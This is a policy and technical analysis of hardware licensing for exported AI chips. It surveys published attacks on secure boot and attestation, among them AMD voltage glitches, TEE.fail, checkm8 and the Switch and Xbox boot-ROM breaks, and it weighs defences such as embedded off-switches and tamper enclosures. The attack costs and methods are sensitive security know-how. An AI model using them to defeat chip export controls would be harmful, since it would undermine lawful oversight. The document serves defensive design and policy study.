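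Losing debug access would mostly hurt lawful customers, because smugglers can hardly send a broken chip back to the vendor. Engineers might be unable to tell why a particular chip produces wrong answers once a week. The vendor can still reproduce, on its own laboratory chips, faults that affect a whole chip model, because those chips can keep debug access. Signed diagnostic programs can also find and repair some faults without a test port, as Nvidia's memory repairs on Hopper chips show.

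The vendor would lose the ability to investigate a fault peculiar to one exported chip. Such faults may be rare, but they can be the first sign of a manufacturing problem, and a cloud company with tens of thousands of GPUs will want someone to be able to look inside one that is corrupting its results.

A one-way repair state would preserve most of that ability. Caliptra already treats a chip in repair as having left the working fleet. The customer would send the faulty chip to the vendor and receive a different one. The vendor would unlock the faulty chip with a token that works only on that chip, study it and scrap it. This wastes some chips that a technician could have fixed, and it requires the vendor to account for every chip it unlocks. For exported AI chips, that is probably better than an unlock that works in the customer's own building, where a regulator would have to rely on the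 customer to report when the debugging ended.

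## Physical attacks, and licence checks built into hardware

A chip with sound firmware, an up-to-date version counter and no working debug port can still start unapproved code if its circuits make an error during the boot check. An intruder working over the internet can rarely cause such an error, but the chip's owner controls its power and surroundings and can restart it thousands of times until an error lets the code run.

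*Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (Shepherd, Markantonakis and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 50 papers on two kinds of physical attack. Fault injection can use a drop in voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or heat to make a step in the device's computation give the wrong result. Engineers call a brief disturbance of this kind a glitch. A side-channel attack measures the device's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it runs normally. These can vary with the data the device is processing, so enough measurements may reveal a secret key.

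A fault during start-up can make a chip accept firmware it should refuse, but the owner has to induce the fault again at every restart. An owner who stole the chip's attestation key could forge reports about its firmware for as long as anyone trusted that key. The owner still could not forge licences in Petrie's design, because the regulator's private key is never on the chip.

Complex chips are harder to attack physically than simple ones. Shepherd and colleagues point out that a phone's processor runs at over a billion cycles a second, with several cores working at once, which makes it difficult to time a fault or pick out a useful signal. An AI chip in normal operation is difficult to attack for the same reasons. But the boot ROM runs on one small processor before most of the chip is active, so the start-up checks may be easier to disturb than the computation that follows.

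### Cheap glitches on AMD's secure processor

AMD's server CPUs contain a small secure processor that acts as their root of trust. Its boot ROM loads a public key from flash memory on the motherboard and compares the key's fingerprint with one stored in the ROM. The secure processor then uses that key to check the next stage of firmware. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues disturbed the voltage during the comparison and got the boot ROM to accept their own key, which let them run any firmware they liked on the secure processor.

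The attack used a $30 microcontroller and a $12 flash programmer. It required access to the motherboard and some soldering, but no software bug and no knowledge of the boot ROM's internal structure. It worked on all three processor generations that then supported AMD's encrypted virtual machines. Even with the best settings, only one or two attempts in a thousand succeeded, but a failed attempt took about three seconds and the equipment retried automatically. On the slowest of the three processors, success took 46.5 minutes on average. That processor underwent more than 486,000 attempts during the study, so failures did it little harm.

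The attack also exposed the keys that sign attestation reports. AMD had tied the newer of these keys to firmware versions, so that old firmware could not be passed off as new. For each piece of firmware, the scheme starts from a secret for version 255, the highest possible, and hashes it 255 − *v* times to get the secret for version *v*. Hashing is easy but practically impossible to reverse, so version 7 can derive the secret for version 6 but not the one for version 8. Buhren and colleagues labelled their own firmware as version 255, so the boot ROM gave it the starting secrets. On the newest processor, they could then derive a valid key for any combination of firmware versions.

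A regulator might withhold licences until attestation shows that a chip's minimum firmware version has risen. But an owner who had extracted the chip's attestation signing keys could forge a report showing the required version, with a valid signature.

A follow-up study, *faulTPM* (2023), used voltage faults to extract another secret unique to each AMD processor, which protects keys and other sensitive data that the processor stores, encrypted, in ordinary flash memory. Once the attackers had the secret, they only needed to read the flash again to defeat the protection. A record of used licences stored this way would have the same weakness. The owner could probably replace it with an older or invented one, which is another reason to keep the record in fuses.

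Both studies tested attacks on CPUs, not on the start-up of a GPU. They are still relevant to the H100 because its Foundation Security Processor also receives a public key from outside and almost certainly compares it with a stored fingerprint. Whether a glitch could defeat that comparison depends on countermeasures that Nvidia has not described in detail. Buhren and colleagues mention an Nvidia patent for a circuit in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor each other's voltage. They consider it promising, but warn that any given detector might miss some glitches. The patent does not show that the H100 contains the circuit.

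### TEE.fail and borrowed attestation

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that forges attestation without interfering with start-up. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe placing a device between a server's CPU and its memory to observe the data passing between them. The CPU encrypts this data, but the same data at the same memory location always produces the same encrypted pattern. By matching patterns, the researchers recovered a key used to authenticate attestation reports from Intel CPUs. They took the key from a CPU that was fully up to date by Intel's standards.

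Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on second-hand equipment and built theirs with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They also had to modify the server's operating system, which an owner can easily do.

The connection to AI chips is indirect. Customers who rent a confidential GPU usually check a report from the CPU as well as one from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report, which let them present a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's attestation while running work with no protection. They describe no attack on the GPU's firmware or boot sequence, and a device made for plug-in memory modules would not fit the GPU's own memory, which is inside its package.

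How much this matters for licensing depends on what the regulator wants to know. Each of Petrie's licences names one chip, so a regulator could spot a report borrowed from another chip by comparing that name with the identity in the GPU's report. But to check what a whole server was doing, such as whether a training run had stayed under an agreed limit, the regulator might have to rely on the CPU's report.

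The CPU makers do not intend to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats them as out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption on current CPUs with an update, so they expect the attack to remain possible. They discuss two remedies, which are verifying that a machine is in a secure data centre and accepting only specific CPUs known to be in one. These suit a cloud customer, but they do not prevent the use of a smuggled chip that no longer has to prove to anyone that it is trustworthy.

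### Three kinds of adversary

Ansari argues that calling hardware "tamper-proof" is meaningless without naming the attacker. His April 2026 taxonomy sorts attackers into three tiers.

| Adversary | Attacks Ansari expects | What he considers achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Mostly altered firmware, disguised workloads and flaws in the licence check | Current techniques, properly enforced, can in principle deal with these |
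| Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries | Glitches and side-channel attacks, on selected chips | Circumvention that costs more than compliance |
| States with specialised chip laboratories | Editing or probing circuits, and sabotage during design or manufacture | Tampering that leaves evidence inspectors can find |

The AMD results cast doubt on the boundary between the first two rows, because any company can afford $42 of equipment. A large cloud provider is more likely to be deterred by the risk that an employee will report it, which matters less to a smuggler who is already breaking the law. Ansari quotes a warning in the RAND working paper on offline licensing that the H100's existing protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

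Ansari thinks editing the circuits of thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a state. He is more concerned about a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would contain it. Neither secure boot nor a sealed case protects against that, since the chip is already compromised when it leaves the factory.

### When an attack pays

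Whether a physical attack is worthwhile depends on the whole batch of chips, including the ones it ruins. A simple model is:

Profit = N(sV − c − (1 − s)L) − F

N is the number of chips attacked and s is the share that the attacker unlocks. V is the gain from each unlocked chip, c is the cost of working on each chip, and L is the loss when a failed attempt ruins a chip. F is the fixed cost of developing the attack. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real attack. In every row, L is $30,000 and F is $5 million.

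| Case | N | s | V | c | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable attack | 1,000 | 0.9 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $8 million profit |
| Unreliable attack | 1,000 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $12 million loss |
| Unreliable attack, more valuable chips | 1,000 | 0.5 | $60,000 | $2,000 | $8 million profit |
| Reliable attack, more chips | 10,000 | 0.9 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $125 million profit |
| Harmless retries until every chip opens | 1,000 | 1.0 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $14 million profit |

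At the first row's prices, an attacker with 1,000 chips needs a success rate of 74% to break even. A larger batch spreads the fixed cost over more chips, but the break-even rate never falls below 64%, because at that rate the losses on ruined chips equal the gains on successful ones, before counting the fixed cost. A defence that kept the success rate below 64% would therefore make the attack unprofitable at these prices, however many chips the attacker had.

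That protection disappears if failures are harmless. Each attempt at the attack on AMD's processor had far less than a 1% chance of success, but the attacker could keep trying, so this case is closest to the last row. A designer can respond by making failures harmful to the attacker, for instance with a chip that disables itself when it detects tampering, or by requiring the attacker to succeed in many places on the same chip.

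The model also assumes that the attacker wants a profit. A government that cannot buy advanced chips at any price may value an unlocked one at far more than its market price. In the third row, tripling V turns a $12 million loss into an $8 million profit with no improvement in the attack.

### Thousands of checks in place of one

Petrie's 2025 design aims to make the attacker succeed in thousands of places. It spreads small circuits called security blocks across the chip, and each controls some simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or sending data in the right direction. Every block makes its own decision about whether the chip may work:

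1. When the chip gets power, the block's usage allowance starts at zero.
2. The block issues a random number and waits for a licence signed for that number, as in Petrie's earlier scheme of fresh requests.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip's results become useless.

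Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie bases his estimate on a published design with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or fewer than 40,000 transistors. At that size, 10,000 blocks would contain at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. If each block took 46.5 minutes to glitch, like the AMD processor that took longest, and the attacker had to glitch them one at a time, a chip with 10,000 blocks would take 323 days. This estimate doesn't hold if one glitch can affect many blocks at once, so Petrie suggests that blocks run their checks at random times. He also suggests glitch detectors that reset a block's allowance.

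Other attacks remain, and several of them could defeat all the blocks together:

- **Unguarded routes.** An owner might find a way to run useful work through parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie's answer is to audit the layout so that every route passes through several blocks.
- **A shared design flaw.** If all the blocks are copies of one circuit, a mistake in it affects all of them. Petrie would mix several designs on the same chip, some with different cryptography and some with none.
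- **Circuit editing.** A laboratory can alter a chip's wiring with a focused beam of ions. Petrie notes that the parts of modern AI chips are smaller than most common tools can resolve, and the job would take thousands of precise edits per chip.
- **Sabotage in manufacture.** He proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design.
- **Theft of the regulator's key.** Besides having several parties approve each licence, Petrie would use different keys for different batches of chips.

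One of his designs needs no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in a block and gives the regulator a copy. Each licence must contain 50 of those bits, which the block picks at random. After 100 licences, or roughly five years with some restarts, an owner who had kept every licence would know at most half the secret bits. The owner would then have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence, and those bits have about 33.5 million possible combinations. At one guess a second, trying them all would take around a year.

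Ansari rates the off-switches as needing research and development, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. He also doubts that a block of 40,000 transistors has enough room for glitch detectors and protection against side-channel attacks. Even if the extra protection quadrupled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would use only 2% of an H100's transistors. Fitting thousands of blocks into a fast chip without slowing it down could be harder. Petrie also acknowledges that faulty blocks might stop legitimate owners from using their chips.

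The regulator would also have to sign a large number of licences. To calculate the odds of a repeated random number, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the regulator would have to sign ten times as many.

### How much still depends on the boot sequence

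Embedded off-switches remove most of a licence's dependence on secure boot. In the 2025 design, the regulator's key, the meter and the halt mechanism are all built as circuits, so altered firmware cannot replace or delete them. Firmware only carries requests out and licences in, and the circuits treat everything outside them as untrusted. If the owner replaced that firmware, the most it could do to the licence check is fail to deliver licences, which would stop the chip.

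Test access could still undermine the blocks, because scan chains might reach the cells that hold their usage allowances. Petrie's list of attacks omits this attack. To prevent it, the chip's designer would have to leave the blocks out of the scan chains or disable the chains permanently, and either choice makes manufacturing defects harder to find.

Attestation and any rule about which firmware the chip may run would also still depend on the boot sequence. The vendor cannot patch a flawed circuit block as it could firmware, and nobody can replace a key built into the circuit. If someone stole enough of the regulators' keys, every chip built to accept them would remain vulnerable to forged licences for as long as it was in use.

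### Sealed enclosures and evidence of tampering

Another approach keeps the attacker's tools away from the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a secure enclosure containing the AI chip, its memory and a small guarantee processor. The guarantee processor monitors the data going in and out and can stop the chip if it breaks a rule or lacks a licence. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), compares two kinds of enclosure.

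A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it. It can use seals and cameras like those inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Evidence of opening is enough if an inspector will eventually visit and the owner has something to lose. An owner could still report a few opened chips as lost, but could hardly do that with thousands.

A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a fine electrical mesh in its walls, that detect a breach and trigger an automatic response. A battery keeps them working when the power is off. Erasing keys would not stop a smuggler, so to enforce an export licence, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently before the attacker can disable the sensors. Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to do that, including built-in antifuses (one-time switches that close permanently), a damaging surge of voltage, and a small heat-producing charge on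 the chip.

| Approach | Effect of tampering | Use against a chip nobody can find | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Leaves marks for an inspector | None | 2 to 10 person-years to adapt existing methods; deployable in 1 to 3 years |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | Disables the chip, if designed to | Good, if the sensors hold | Several years to reach a very high standard |
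| Embedded off-switches | The remaining blocks still refuse to work | Good, if most blocks hold | No prototype; needs new chips |

An enclosure would have made the AMD attack harder, because the attackers needed to reach the motherboard. But it would have to surround more than the chip. Power comes from outside the enclosure, and if the voltage regulators are also outside, the owner can tamper with them without breaking the seal. The enclosure would then need its own voltage sensors.

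The guarantee processor also has its own firmware, so this design still relies on secure boot. Petrie and Aarne call a voltage glitch during the signature check the most common physical attack on secure boot, and they want the guarantee processor to resist it. This design has an advantage over putting the licence in the main firmware because the processor can be small and open to inspection, like the security module that CNAS proposed. Ansari notes that a single enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is also a single point of failure.

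Strong enclosures already exist for much smaller devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products held Level 4, the top FIPS 140 rating for cryptographic equipment, while the H100 held Level 2. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost, c in the model above, largely determines whether an attack on thousands of chips would pay.

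AI chips are harder to seal than those devices. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so an enclosure has to let air or liquid pass through it or let the heat cross its wall. Data centres also need to repair their machines. When Meta trained a large model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. An enclosure around a single chip wastes little hardware when something fails. One around a whole rack is easier to design, but it would need spare chips inside because opening it for repairs would defeat its purpose.

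Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team could develop a working system with a tamper-evident enclosure for $10 million to $100 million, and that it could be in use within two to four years if it fits easily into existing servers. Building the protection into new chips would take longer. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier AI development. If chip companies began at the end of 2026, the new chips would replace the old ones between about September 2030 and late 2034. A government that wanted to require such protection sooner would also have to write the standard for it, because Petrie and colleagues found no existing tamper-protection standard suitable for AI chips.

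## What locked phones and game consoles show

No AI chip has yet had to enforce a licence against its owner, so most of the practical evidence about mandatory secure boot comes from phones and game consoles. For decades, hobbyists and researchers have tried to get around the measures that manufacturers use to stop owners from running unapproved software on these devices.

Supporters of licensing find these devices encouraging. An iPhone blocks software that Apple has not approved, even after years in its owner's possession. They argue that if Apple can do this in a mass-market product, a chip designer should be able to do it in a $30,000 processor. One CNAS document lists the iPhone first among its examples of how widely companies already use the necessary technology. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) repeats the example and calls the Secure Enclave, a security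 processor inside Apple's chips, "highly reliable". Both documents add that the features need hardening first, so they present the approach as workable but do not claim that today's AI chips are ready.

### How an iPhone starts

Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a boot sequence much like the one a licensed AI chip would need. The main processor first runs its boot ROM, which contains Apple's public key. The boot ROM uses the key to check a second program, iBoot, and iBoot checks the core of the operating system. Chips up to the A9 have one extra stage. If a check fails, the phone enters recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer to restore it.

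The Secure Enclave has its own secure boot to check its software. CNAS credits the Secure Enclave with keeping unapproved firmware and operating systems off the device, but Apple attributes this mostly to the boot ROM and iBoot. The distinction mattered in 2019, when an attack defeated the boot ROM but not the Secure Enclave.

### Five public breaks

The times below run from a device's release to the first public report of the break.

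| Device and flaw | Time until broken | What the attack needs | What it affects | Did new hardware fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A5 to A11 chips, checkm8 (2019) | 8 years for the oldest, 2 for the newest | The device and a USB connection, at every start | iPhone 4S to iPhone X and several iPads | Yes, from the A12 |
| Apple A12 and A13 chips, usbliter8 (2026) | Nearly 8 and nearly 7 years | The device, a USB connection and a small circuit board | iPhone XS, XR and 11, and some other devices | Apparently, in later chips |
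| Nintendo Switch, boot ROM flaw (2018) | 13 months | The device and a USB connection, at every start | Every Switch made by then | Yes, later the same year |
| PlayStation 3, signing key (2010) | 4 years | Only the key, once it was public | Every console that trusted the key | Only a different key could help |
| Xbox One, boot ROM attack (2026) | 12 years | The console's circuits, special equipment and a great many restarts | The original 2013 model | Yes, later models are unaffected |

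In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the iPhone's boot ROM. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) reported that it was the first public exploit of this kind since 2010 and affected hundreds of millions of devices. Apple could not fix those devices with an update. Apple had already corrected the flaw in newer chips, but Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) noted that the company was still selling the vulnerable iPhone 8. Trail of Bits doubted that Apple would redesign the older chips, since it had not done so after the 2010 exploit.

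Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* notes that checkm8 required physical access, had to be repeated each time the phone started, and did not get past the Secure Enclave. A thief still needed the passcode to decrypt the owner's existing data, as The Register (2019) explained. This protected the owner's privacy but would have done little to enforce licensing, because the person holding the phone could still run any software they chose.

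The A12 and A13 chips removed an earlier fatal flaw and seemed safe until June 2026, when Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) described a new boot ROM exploit that combines a hardware bug in the USB controller with a configuration mistake. The exploit takes under two seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reports that the older A11 is not vulnerable in the same way, because its USB code resets a memory address that the later chips do not reset. The A13's pointer authentication, which protects the stored addresses that tell the processor where to resume after a subroutine, complicated the attack but did not prevent it.

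### Nvidia's own case

The Switch is the most relevant of these devices because Nvidia designed its processor, the Tegra X1, and wrote the boot ROM. The console went on sale in March 2017. In April 2018, Kate Temkin of the ReSwitched group disclosed a flaw that let people run their own code on any Switch then available, according to Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles* (2018).

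The flaw was in a recovery mode. This mode normally accepts only signed software, according to *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* by fail0verflow, a hacking group that also found the flaw. Nvidia had therefore sensibly checked recovery firmware like any other. But the boot ROM has to receive data before it can check a signature, and a programming error in the receiving code let an attacker take control before the check. The two Apple exploits also begin with data sent over USB to a chip in a recovery mode. An AI chip may have no USB port, but its boot code still has to accept messages from a host computer that the owner controls.

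Keeping the boot code of the Nintendo Switch's Tegra X1 chip secret did not protect it for long. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), a study of Nvidia's later Tegra X2, recounts that the X1's boot ROM was unpublished and protected against reading, so researchers had to extract it before they could study it. At least two groups then found the same flaw, and The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported that a third was building a product around that flaw or a very similar one. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) describes a project that began with no knowledge of the console and independently found many of the flaws that others were publishing. If several small teams can find the same bug within about a year, a state laboratory probably can too.

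Nintendo could fix the boot ROM only during manufacture, and it soon did. Shaikh, in *New Nintendo Switch Units Can’t Be Exploited via the “Fusée Gelée” Hack*, reported that new consoles were immune but more than 15 million older ones remained vulnerable. The case is weak evidence about the H100's boot ROM, which Nvidia designed years later for a different kind of chip. The Register noted that even the X2, released in 2016, did not have this flaw.

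### A signing mistake at Sony

The PlayStation 3's secure boot failed without any error in its boot ROM. Sony's signature method requires a new secret random number for every signature, but Sony reused the same one. Two such signatures give two equations with the same two unknowns, the random number and the private key, so anyone can solve for the key with ordinary algebra. Members of fail0verflow announced in December 2010 that they had done this (Engadget, *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?*, 2010). Days later, another hacker published the console's root key, which let anyone sign code as Sony (SiliconANGLE, *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3*, 2011).

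A licensing regulator would have far more opportunities to repeat Sony's mistake of reusing a random number across signatures, which exposed its private key. Sony signed software releases, whereas Petrie's embedded off-switches could require 23,000 licence signatures a second. A licence scheme should use one of the newer signature methods, which avoid the danger by computing the number from the message and the private key.

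Another secret shared by many Sony devices has since leaked. Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* reports that someone published boot ROM keys for the PlayStation 5 at the end of 2025, five years after the console's release. The keys let researchers decrypt the start-up code and look for bugs, but they do not unlock the console by themselves. IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak* concludes that only new chips with different keys would fully solve the problem.

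### The console that lasted twelve years

The Xbox One is the best evidence that a company can build mandatory secure boot that lasts. Tony Chen of Microsoft explained the design in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), when the console was almost six years old. He said Microsoft had assumed an attacker could alter anything read from the console's disk, flash or main memory. Microsoft trusted only the processor, which it developed with AMD.

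In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen defeated the boot ROM of the original Xbox One with two precisely timed voltage glitches. His abstract, Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), describes the console's defenses. Each version of the software above the boot ROM had its own keys, so breaking one version did not help with the next. The boot ROM itself was small, paused for random periods to disrupt an attacker's timing, and had several layers of redundant checks. Microsoft had also disabled the debug interfaces, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

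The Xbox One's security has been broken, but only on the original 2013 hardware. The later One S, One X and Series consoles are not affected, according to KitGuru's *After 12 years, the Xbox One has been hacked*, so headlines about "the Xbox One" overstate the reach of the break. On the original model the compromise is complete and permanent. Gaasedelen can decrypt every stage of the firmware and bypass all the later signature checks.

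Each glitch works about once in a hundred tries, so both work together about once in 10,000 tries, and finding the right settings took millions of runs. The attack on AMD's server processors, which had far weaker defences, succeeded once or twice in a thousand tries. Microsoft's precautions cut the success rate by a factor of ten or twenty and made the preparation much harder. That was enough to protect a games business for the life of the product, but it might not be enough for a chip that a government badly wants to unlock.

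### RAND's reading of the record

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from a broader set of failures. The paper, led by researchers at RAND, examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Gabriel Kulp, a co-author, also led the RAND paper that proposed offline licensing.

The paper lists failures to implement secure boot robustly at Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia and on Android devices. It also lists some failures of related features, including a certified Intel security module that a graduate student defeated with a laptop in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. The paper also criticises how companies test their chips. Independent security laboratories rarely get to attack them before release.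 Nvidia had no programme that paid people for reporting bugs, and companies that did have one rarely offered more than $100,000, which is little more than the price of three H100s.

From this, Baker and colleagues judge that on-chip mechanisms will probably have "irreparable design flaws" that let people circumvent them, unless someone makes a major effort to prevent this, which could include replacing millions of chips. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues add that such an effort may be feasible given more time, and that existing mechanisms may turn out to be secure enough.

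The list supports the claim that secure boot often fails. It can't show how often, because it leaves out products whose secure boot wasn't broken and doesn't record how long the others lasted before they failed. The paper also concerns a different adversary, a state determined to hide violations, which is harder to resist than most smugglers. But it assumes that inspectors can visit, so the chips need only reveal tampering, rather than prevent it.

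The paper cites the iPhone as a sign of progress because public methods for unlocking one worked only on phones with software several years out of date. This no longer holds for A12 and A13 phones, whose boot ROM has been exploitable since June 2026 however recent the software. The paper also says that Nvidia's GPUs have no processor reserved for security, but the H100's Foundation Security Processor appears to be one, so Nvidia may have done more than the paper recognizes.

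### Where AI chips differ

The most obvious difference between consoles and AI chips is price. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of a talk by Chen, explains that console makers sell the hardware below cost and earn their money from games. Microsoft wanted unlocking an Xbox to cost more than ten games, or about $600. It did not try to stop attackers who would spend thousands of dollars on the tools that chip makers use for analysis. An AI chip costs about 50 times that $600, so a laboratory with those tools would be a minor expense for someone with a warehouse of the chips.

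Having to attack many chips helps the defender only if each attack is slow. A hobbyist needs to unlock only one console, but an AI developer needs thousands of chips. If an attack as fast as usbliter8 existed for an AI chip, 10,000 chips would take less than six hours of running time. An attack like the one on the Xbox One would take more than eight hours on average for each successful start, assuming three seconds per attempt as in the AMD study. One set of equipment would need nine and a half years to start 10,000 chips. A hundred sets would need about five weeks, but they would have to start again whenever the chips lost power. A well-funded project might accept that, so even Microsoft's defences would hinder large-scale use without ruling it out.

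A state that breaks a device can also keep the method secret. Most of the people who broke these devices wanted recognition or to run their own software, and they published their methods. Trail of Bits wrote in 2019 that it would not be surprised if Cellebrite, a company that extracts data from phones, had already been using the flaw behind checkm8. The years in the table are therefore upper limits on how long each device lasted, and some may have been broken long before anyone published.

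How long a console's locks last depends on motive as well as engineering. The PlayStation 3 officially supported Linux until Sony removed the option. According to Engadget, the hacking group fail0verflow said it aimed to bring Linux back to every console, not to enable piracy. A reader of Schneier on Security's *Sony PS3 Security Broken* joked that official Linux support had been the console's best security feature. The Xbox One has a developer mode that lets owners run their own programs, so hobbyists had less reason to attack it. Designers of a licensed AI chip could not count on a similar delay, because skilled, well-paid people would start attacking the first units sold.

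Console makers can also keep most owners updating, because they can ban modified consoles from online play and new games often require new system software. Chip vendors lack this leverage, since someone training a model on smuggled H100s needs no online service from Nvidia and can run a working machine for years without updating it.

A smuggler needs Nvidia's driver, and AI software gradually stops supporting old versions. This puts some pressure to update on an owner who has stayed on a release without a licence check. The pressure is weak because Nvidia offers drivers for download and a smuggler can get them through anyone. An owner who had already defeated the boot check could remove the licence code from each new release, but someone would have to repeat that work every time, as console hackers often do after an update.

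### Whether a late break would matter

Because chips are eventually replaced, a break in the boot checks after several years could be tolerable. Suppose a vendor sells an AI chip at a steady rate for three years, and each chip works for five years. If the checks failed 13 months after sales began, as on the Switch, and the vendor never corrected the chip, the licence would cover only about 4% of the chips' combined working life. If they failed after four years, as on the PlayStation 3, it would cover about half. If they lasted eight years, it would cover all of it.

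Fixing the flaw promptly would greatly improve the first figure, because most of the chips would still be unsold. A vendor can quickly fix a boot ROM bug if it can alter the chip during manufacture, as Nintendo did. Fixing weak protection against glitches may require a new chip design, which takes years.

The value of the years in which a lock holds depends on the purpose of the controls. If the aim is to keep a rival behind the leading AI developers, the early years matter most. By the time someone unlocks a four-year-old chip, the leaders will have moved to faster ones, and the unlocked chip will do less to close the gap. A late unlock matters more if the aim is to deny a particular dangerous capability to anyone outside the rules. CNAS points out that better algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed for any given capability, so a chip unlocked in its fifth year may be enough for a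 capability that required more hardware when the chip was sold.

A late break also does much less harm if the licence is added to existing controls. Chips that smugglers would have obtained anyway would have been unusable for several years, and the break would only end that benefit. But several proposals offer easier export terms for licensed chips. A government might then allow hundreds of thousands of extra chips abroad because it could switch them off. A break in the fourth year would end its control over all those still running, and could leave more uncontrolled computing power overseas than if the government had never introduced the licence.

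## The owner's control over the chip

Mandatory secure boot restricts lawful buyers as well as smugglers, because the chip applies the same signature check no matter who owns it. A university that buys a rack of licensed AI chips can't fix a firmware bug itself, remove a feature it distrusts, or keep the chips running on its own code once the vendor stops supporting them.

Programmers were arguing about locks of this kind some twenty years before anyone proposed them for AI chips.

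### The trusted-computing debate

In the early 2000s, Microsoft, Intel, AMD and other companies were planning security hardware for personal computers under the name "trusted computing". Some of it would stop one program from reading another's memory, or protect stored keys from viruses. The controversial feature was remote attestation, which would let a computer prove to a website or company what software it was running.

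Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, argued for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that attestation helps owners when it reveals changes made by a virus but harms them when it reveals changes they made themselves and someone else dislikes. His example was Microsoft's MSN service, which had briefly refused to serve web pages to rival browsers. People got around the block by having their browsers identify themselves as Microsoft's, which attestation would have exposed. Owners could decline to attest, but websites could then turn them away, so Schoen thought the choice was worth little.

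Schoen's remedy was "owner override", a name he was already using in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). An owner who was physically at the computer could make it report whatever software they chose. A virus can't be physically present, so the report would still expose changes the owner didn't know about. Schoen acknowledged that game servers couldn't use attestation to catch cheats, and that a project that spread its calculations over strangers' computers couldn't be sure of the results. He thought the override was worth these losses. CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a post on a Princeton blog, agreed that it would remove most of the harm. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen wrote that the companies had so far resisted it.

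Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, rejected trusted computing entirely and called it "treacherous computing". His essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* describes computers that keep downloading new rules and lose some functions if their owners block the downloads. An AI chip that halts when its licence runs out is closely similar. Stallman also warned that a company could change the terms once people depended on the product.

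Stallman later changed his view of the hardware, though not of the principle. In 2015 he judged the security chips in PCs harmless because they had failed as a platform for remote attestation. By 2022 a newer version of the chips supported remote attestation, and he called the threat "terrifyingly real". He also cited a Google attestation service that keeps some banking apps from running on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android.

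The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (GPLv3, 2007) made the principle a condition for using code released under the license. A company that sells a consumer device containing GPLv3 software must give buyers any keys they need to install a modified version, and the device must not stop working merely because they modified the software.

The rule would hardly affect a licensed AI chip, because it applies to products that people normally use for personal or household purposes, and a data-centre processor is not one. It also doesn't cover firmware that the vendor wrote and published under other terms. But the foundation reserved the right to extend the rule if locked devices became a serious problem in other fields.

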